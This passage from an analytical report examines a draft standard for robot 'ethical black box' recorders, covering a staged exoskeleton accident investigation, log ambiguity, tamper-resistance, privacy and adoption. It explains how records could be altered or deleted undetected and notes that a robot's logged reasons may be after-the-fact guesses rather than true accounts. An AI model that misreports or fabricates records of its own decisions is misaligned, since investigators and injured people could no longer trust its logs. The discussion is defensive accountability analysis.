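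The investigators made four recommendations. Co-workers should keep a minimum distance from anyone wearing the exoskeleton, and a senior manager's instruction to stop or to wait for a supervisor should be binding. The exoskeleton should have a fail-safe so that a power cut can't freeze it under load, and an alarm to warn the wearer if the EMG sensors fail. The advice on distance and supervision could have come from the interviews alone. The alarm responds to a real fault that nobody had written into the script.

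### Did the exoskeleton's recorder follow the draft?

The exoskeleton recorder probably didn't follow the draft standard, although Winfield, Salvini and Jirotka worked on both. The exoskeleton paper cites the draft for the general idea of the recorder but does not claim to comply with it. It describes a CSV table and does not mention separate record types, labelled fields or checksums. The 12 recorded values also don't include the robot's own time, which the draft requires. The recorder did sample twice as fast as the draft's default, and its data travelled from the robot to the laptop, as the one-way rule requires.

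The team had good reason to choose CSV for a single prototype, since any spreadsheet program can open it. The best-documented investigation therefore tested only whether having a log was useful. It provides no evidence about the usefulness of the draft standard, including whether investigators could work with its record format or decision codes.

### All-zero data and the heartbeat proposal

Winfield and colleagues report that all-zero records could mean either that the robot had failed or that the recorder was faulty. This is more accurate than their earlier statement in the same paper that the all-zero data were "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss.

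Some of the zeros can't have been real measurements, since a motor in a heated room doesn't cool to zero degrees in a second. A microcontroller without power couldn't have sent them, so either it had another source of power or the laptop wrote zeros when no data arrived. In the second case, a dropped Bluetooth connection would have produced the same rows. The conclusion was still reasonable because testimony also supported it. Paul said that the device had stopped responding, and the paramedic found it stiff.

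To remove the ambiguity, the team's debriefing with the investigators produced the idea of a "heartbeat", a regular record that means only that the robot is switched on and working. The paper doesn't specify how it would operate. Suppose that the robot sends the heartbeat and that the recorder, on its own power supply, keeps writing timestamps whether or not anything arrives. An investigator could then draw the following conclusions:

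| Heartbeat | Recorder's timestamps | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| continues | continue, but sensor values are missing | a sensor or its wiring failed |
| stops | continue | the robot lost power or the connection broke |
| stops | stop | the recorder failed, perhaps along with the robot |

A heartbeat alone would therefore not have proved that the exoskeleton lost power. The recorder would also need to log the state of the connection, much as Winfield's e-puck function returned different codes for a failed connection and for bad data. Draft 0.1 already requires the robot time, which works much like a heartbeat because an advancing clock shows that the robot is running. Requiring recorders to mark a missing reading as missing, instead of writing a zero, would also help.

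### Lessons for investigators

Macrae and Hughes found the log hard to understand, particularly the data from the EMG sensors and the control system. They suggested a visualisation tool that could plot values over time or replay the data as an animation. Winfield had one to present by June 2024, according to the programme for a project event in Oxford (RoboTIPS, 2024). Macrae and Hughes would also have liked an exoskeleton specialist on the team to interpret the readings and put detailed questions to the manufacturer. A plot might have made the drop to zero easier to spot, but a specialist would still have had to judge what the zeros meant.

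The investigators were less certain about when to read the log. They had interviewed the witnesses first, and afterwards thought they could have asked more pointed questions if they had started with the data. But they warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading because they record only part of what happened. Salvini and colleagues have a similar worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which researchers have studied in aviation and medicine.

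In the scuffle, an investigator who began with the log would have seen that the exoskeleton's arms had not moved and might have considered Mike's accusation refuted before interviewing anyone. A sensible compromise would be to hear the witnesses' own accounts first, then read the log, then return to the witnesses with specific questions.

### How strong is the evidence?

The team never staged a case without a recorder for comparison, so the cases don't establish the exoskeleton paper's conclusion that the recorder had a "critical role" in supporting the investigation. In the exoskeleton case, the testimony of Paul and the paramedic already pointed to a malfunction. The log helped by making a power failure much more likely than the manager's theory of a wrong movement, but nobody knows what the investigators would have concluded without it.

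The team also chose the faults itself and judged whether the investigators had found them. A total loss of power is among the easiest faults to spot in a log. A slightly miscalibrated sensor or a bad decision by a neural network would have been a harder test.

Another weakness is that the lead investigator, Macrae, was not fully independent. Winkle and colleagues planned to exclude project researchers from the investigating team, but Macrae co-wrote both that plan and the 2020 paper by Winfield and colleagues that argued for the recorder, so he already had a stake in the idea. He had not seen the scenarios, however, and his expertise made the investigations more realistic. The plan also called for the witnesses to include a neighbour with no background in robotics and a paramedic played by a real healthcare professional, but laboratory colleagues played both parts in the pilot.

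Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the strict repeatability expected of scientific experiments, but say the same is true of any experiment with real robots and real people. This fairly explains why performances vary, but it doesn't address the lack of a comparison. Researchers who study people can't repeat a session exactly either, so they recruit enough participants to average out the differences and assign some of them to a control group.

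Even a small trial would help, with several pairs of investigators receiving the same photographs and recorded interviews and only half of them also receiving the log. The team could then compare how often each group found the cause and how confident its members were. The trial could usefully include a case in which the log is incomplete or misleading, since the investigators saw this as a danger.

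The staged accidents are more convincing as a way of finding design faults, because a single case is enough to show that a fault exists. An unplanned sensor failure and columns of zeros exposed problems that the written draft had not addressed.

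## Access, security, privacy and adoption

Draft 0.1 has no rules on who may read the recorder's data. Winfield promised to extend the draft in later versions. Besides access, it leaves out:

- encryption, both in storage and on the link to a networked recorder
- how long to keep data, apart from the rule that new records overwrite old ones
- consent from the people the robot records
- protection that would let the storage survive a crash.

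### Who may read the log

Winfield and colleagues have written more about who should investigate than about how investigators would get the data. In 2020, they proposed a team with an independent lead investigator, independent experts on human-robot interaction and on robot hardware and software, a senior manager from the accident site, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. They expected the manufacturer to supply the log. In their fictional case of the injured grandmother, the team extracts 24 hours of data, including where she and other people were in her flat, with no mention of anyone's permission.

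Real investigators may have more trouble getting data. Salvini and colleagues note that Apple refused to unlock the iPhone of one of the 2015 San Bernardino attackers, and that in 2017 Amazon refused to give police the data from a murder suspect's Echo speaker. The FBI got into the phone with a third party's help, and the Echo's owner eventually agreed to release his recordings. Salvini and colleagues attribute such refusals to concern for the owners' privacy. A robot manufacturer that also wanted to avoid a lawsuit could give the same reason, and an outsider would struggle to tell which motive mattered more.

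It is also unclear who would make the request. Winfield and colleagues noted in 2020 that social robots had no equivalent of the UK's air accident investigators. They thought accidents in care homes could go to the health and social care regulator or the workplace safety regulator, but doubted that either had the expertise. Where no regulator was responsible, people could only contact the manufacturer.

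Another unsettled question is whether a court may use the log. In aviation, investigators may use what they collect only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or support legal claims. Winfield and colleagues treated this restriction as a lesson for robotics. Yet Winfield and Jirotka wrote in 2017 that one purpose of the recorder is to help establish who is responsible. Allowing the log in court would give manufacturers a reason to record as little as possible, and draft 0.1 allows them to record almost nothing. But without it, an injured person could lose the best evidence of what went wrong.

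A technical standard can't settle that question, but it could require a way to export a complete copy of the log, which any investigator would need. Salvini and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it should always be possible to inspect and extract a recorder's raw data, but Draft 0.1 doesn't require this.

The year before the draft appeared, *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues including Jirotka and Winfield, proposed much wider access. Companies would publish anonymised recorder data so that independent researchers could study accidents and near misses. This goes beyond aviation, where companies disclose individual incident reports voluntarily and the public sees only approved analyses of the combined data. The proposal would work well for motor positions and battery levels, but it would be much harder to apply to sound and images from a home,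 because a voice or a living room can identify someone even without a name.

### What the checksum can and cannot detect

The draft defines the recorder as a system for "securely" recording data, but its only safeguard is the checksum at the end of each record. The checksum can reveal accidental damage from a failing memory card, but not deliberate alteration. Its calculation involves no secret, and an open standard has to publish it so that everyone can check the records. An operator could therefore change the reason for a decision from "obstacle detected" to "user command" and recalculate the checksum, and the record would look intact.

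The draft specifies a non-cryptographic function, which is designed for speed rather than to resist forgery. A cryptographic function alone wouldn't prevent forgery either, because the operator could recompute that too. The recorder would need to sign each record with a secret key that the operator can't extract, such as one held in a protected chip. Only the recorder could then produce a valid signature, which anyone could check.

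Signing individual records would still not reveal a deletion. Robot data records have no serial numbers, and the recorder logs user commands at irregular times, so someone could delete a "Halt" command that the robot had ignored without leaving an obvious gap, then change the total in the Data Data record to match. If each new record included a cryptographic hash of the previous one, a deletion in the middle of the log would be detectable. To guard against someone cutting off the end of the log, where the accident would be recorded, the recorder could regularly send its latest hash to an outside party.

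These are established techniques. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks using software tools. The recorder seals the record of each run, exports a signed copy for auditors, and uses existing standards for signatures and trusted timestamps. Similar measures would add little to a robot recorder's storage needs, at least compared with images.

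Even a signed log is only as trustworthy as whoever controls the recorder. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) attributes the credibility of flight recorders to independence from the operator, both in who builds and seals the device and in who controls how it is opened and read. Draft 0.1 requires neither. A manufacturer could write the recorder software, run it on the robot's processor and keep the only signing key. Because the manufacturer may be under investigation, a robot recorder would need to be independent of both the manufacturer and the operator.

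If the recorder's log is not encrypted, anyone who removes the memory card can read the user's conversations in a text editor. But if only the manufacturer can decrypt the log, investigators again depend on its goodwill, a dependence the recorder was supposed to end. An independent body could hold a second key, but someone would first have to decide which body and when it may use the key.

### Recording people at home

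Based on the frame size in the draft, a 64 GB card would hold an estimated 100,000 or more pictures of a user's home. The recorder can also store sound clips and the text of everything the user says to the robot. Without images or sound, the same card could hold years of that text. The card's size and the fields recorded therefore determine how long the data last, regardless of how long an investigator might need them.

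Recent research suggests that many people would object to robots recording clear images in private spaces. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026) surveyed 62 people. It found that 66% would not let a robot clearly scan everything in their private spaces, and 78% were uncomfortable with robots capturing clear images of private information. Most were also uncomfortable with robots storing such images while carrying out a task. The sample was small. The study also concerned navigation, and people might be more willing to accept images kept only for accident investigation.

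The participants more often regarded two other kinds of image, depth images and segmented images, as protecting their privacy. A depth image records how far away things are, and a segmented image labels areas as, for example, floor, chair or person. Either might show an investigator that someone was lying beside an overturned chair without showing the person's face. Draft 0.1 has a field for ordinary camera images but no separate field for depth or segmented images.

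Technical limits on recording may not be enough. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) tested a robot in family homes. The researchers limited the number of photos, processed data locally where possible, agreed with each family where the robot could go and provided privacy switches. Some participants still found the system intrusive. The paper suggested letting families inspect the data the robot had captured, which would be a useful addition to the draft too. At present, a family that obtained a log could read its text but would need software to turn the image data back into pictures.

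Consent is particularly difficult in care. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) lists always-on microphones, video recording and silent background uploads as common risks, and notes that consent is rarely a one-time event because residents' cognitive abilities change, staff rotate and relatives visit. The fictional grandmother in the 2020 paper had recently complained of becoming more forgetful, so she might have agreed to the recorder when the robot arrived and since forgotten it. Her cleaner and neighbour might never have agreed to it.

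The same paper recommends simple ways for users to pause sensing or narrow its scope. But a recorder that users can switch off completely would be of little use if an accident happened during the pause. A reasonable compromise would be to let users pause sound and images while the recorder continued to log movements and decisions. It should also log the pause, since an investigator could otherwise mistake the missing sound for a broken microphone.

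Another option is to keep less data unless something goes wrong. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends that future standards require robots to have black boxes covering the minutes before an adverse event. It also warns that the boxes would give attackers another place to steal data from. Keeping only a few minutes of images would limit the damage from such a theft, but it would work less well for harms that develop slowly, like the girl's attachment to her robot dog. *Beyond Tasks* (2026) still treats as open research questions what data companion robots should collect and how long they should keep it.

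### Robots' own accounts

Salvini and colleagues considered what happens when a robot can describe an accident in ordinary language. A robot can't legally testify, because it is neither a natural nor a legal person, but a court might accept its account as another way of presenting its stored data. They argue that investigators shouldn't assume such an account is accurate, because an explanation produced after the event may not match how the robot made the decision. Challenging the account may require an expensive expert on that particular AI model. It might also require help from the manufacturer, which could itself be a party to the case. They add that UK courts presume a computer was working properly unless someone shows otherwise.

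A robot's designers may also have had aims other than producing accurate evidence. Salvini and colleagues cite the example of a car that warns drowsy drivers. The manufacturer might set the alarm to go off at the slightest sign of drowsiness to reduce its own liability. In court, the alarm could then make an alert driver look negligent.

This argument also applies to the short reason that draft 0.1 lets a robot attach to a decision code. In a simple robot, the rule that makes it turn when a sensor reading passes a threshold can also log "obstacle detected", so the reason records which rule the program followed. But if a neural network chooses the movement and a separate language model supplies the reason, the text may be only a plausible guess. The two kinds of reason would look the same in the log. The draft could fix this by adding a field that shows which part of the software wrote the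 reason and whether it did so before or after the decision.

Investigators should also compare the robot's logged reason with its sensor readings. If the robot logged "obstacle detected" but none of its sensors registered anything nearby, either the reason is wrong or a sensor failed. This check is possible only if the recorder stored the readings, which the draft makes optional.

Early on, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues on the RoboTIPS team wrote in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that nobody should treat a robot's account of its own actions as neutral. Still, an imperfect record may be the only evidence when no person saw the accident. Salvini and colleagues report a survey about a self-driving car that hits a girl with no witnesses. In that survey, 73% of respondents expected a ban on driving software that could not recall such an event.

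### Comparison with other recorders and standards

Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments*, describe a black box for robots that move beds and trolleys around hospitals. They posted the paper a month after draft 0.1, but its latest references are from 2018, so the work is probably older. Their prototype runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. A configuration file lists the robot's data sources and the names and types of their variables, and a filter for each source converts the data to a common format. To move the black box to another robot, a developer edits the file and adds filters for any new interfaces.

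Draft 0.1 specifies a fixed menu of fields, which makes recorders easier to compare if their robots have similar sensors. Some fields are defined by the manufacturer, and a configuration file stored with the log would tell investigators what these contain. Mitrevski and colleagues' recorder for hospital robots has a separate power supply and copies its data to a central server when the robot returns to its charging station. An accident is therefore less likely to interrupt the recording, and the record of it is less likely to be overwritten. Technicians can view and download the data remotely, which is convenient for repairs, but Mitrevski and colleagues focused on diagnosing faults and did not set rules on who may see the data.

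IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, complements the draft. The standard defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators, so a developer can specify or assess how much each group should be able to find out. It does not define a file format. Winfield helped write both documents, but draft 0.1 does not cite IEEE 7001 or state which level a compliant recorder would reach.

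Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Social robots are not high-risk as a class, so whether the logging duty applies depends on a robot's use and the product laws that cover it. The Act doesn't prescribe a log format. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes defining a standard format and being able to detect attempts to tamper with the logging system. Draft 0.1 would help developers with the format but not with detecting tampering.

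The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, it requires manufacturers to ensure that data on safety-related decisions can be recorded and are kept for one year. The data are only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority asks for them, so the rule gives an injured user no right to see them. The regulation also excludes household appliances covered by EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, so it is more likely to apply to a robot that moves hospital beds than to a companion robot in someone's home.

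### Reception and later development

The parliamentary roundtable took place on 9 February 2022, three months before the draft appeared, according to Policy Connect, which organises cross-party groups in the UK parliament. Lord Holmes chaired it, and Lord Clement-Jones, Jirotka and Winfield spoke. Policy Connect reported that the discussion covered transparency, a policy road map and the first steps government should take, but it mentioned no commitments. Daniel Zeichner, a member of parliament, and the group's organiser, Eve Lugg, later promoted the recorder in an article for Times Red Box.

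Researchers have taken up the idea of an ethical black box more than the draft standard's format. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) includes the ethical black box among its recommended practices and mentions RoboTIPS. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey of trustworthy robotics, cites the 2017 proposal. These references show continued interest in recorders, but they don't show that anyone has implemented draft 0.1.

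As of December 2026, there is no sign of the promised second draft or open-source code library, or of a commercial recorder based on the standard. RoboTIPS's funding ended in February 2024, which may explain why the work stopped. Mitrevski and colleagues, by contrast, published the code for their black box. In March 2026, a profile of Winfield in Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* mentioned his standards on ethical risk assessment and transparency but not the ethical black box.

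Manufacturers also have little reason to adopt the draft on their own. They would pay for a device that could provide evidence against them, without knowing who could demand the data, and some customers would dislike being recorded. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a similar problem for AI systems generally: durable logs would make investigations easier, but getting companies to adopt them is harder than designing them. A legal requirement, or a condition of purchase set by hospitals and care providers, would probably increase adoption more than a better file format would. In May 2025, the International Organization for Standardization announced plans for a humanoid robot standard, which could be another route to adoption if it includes a recorder.
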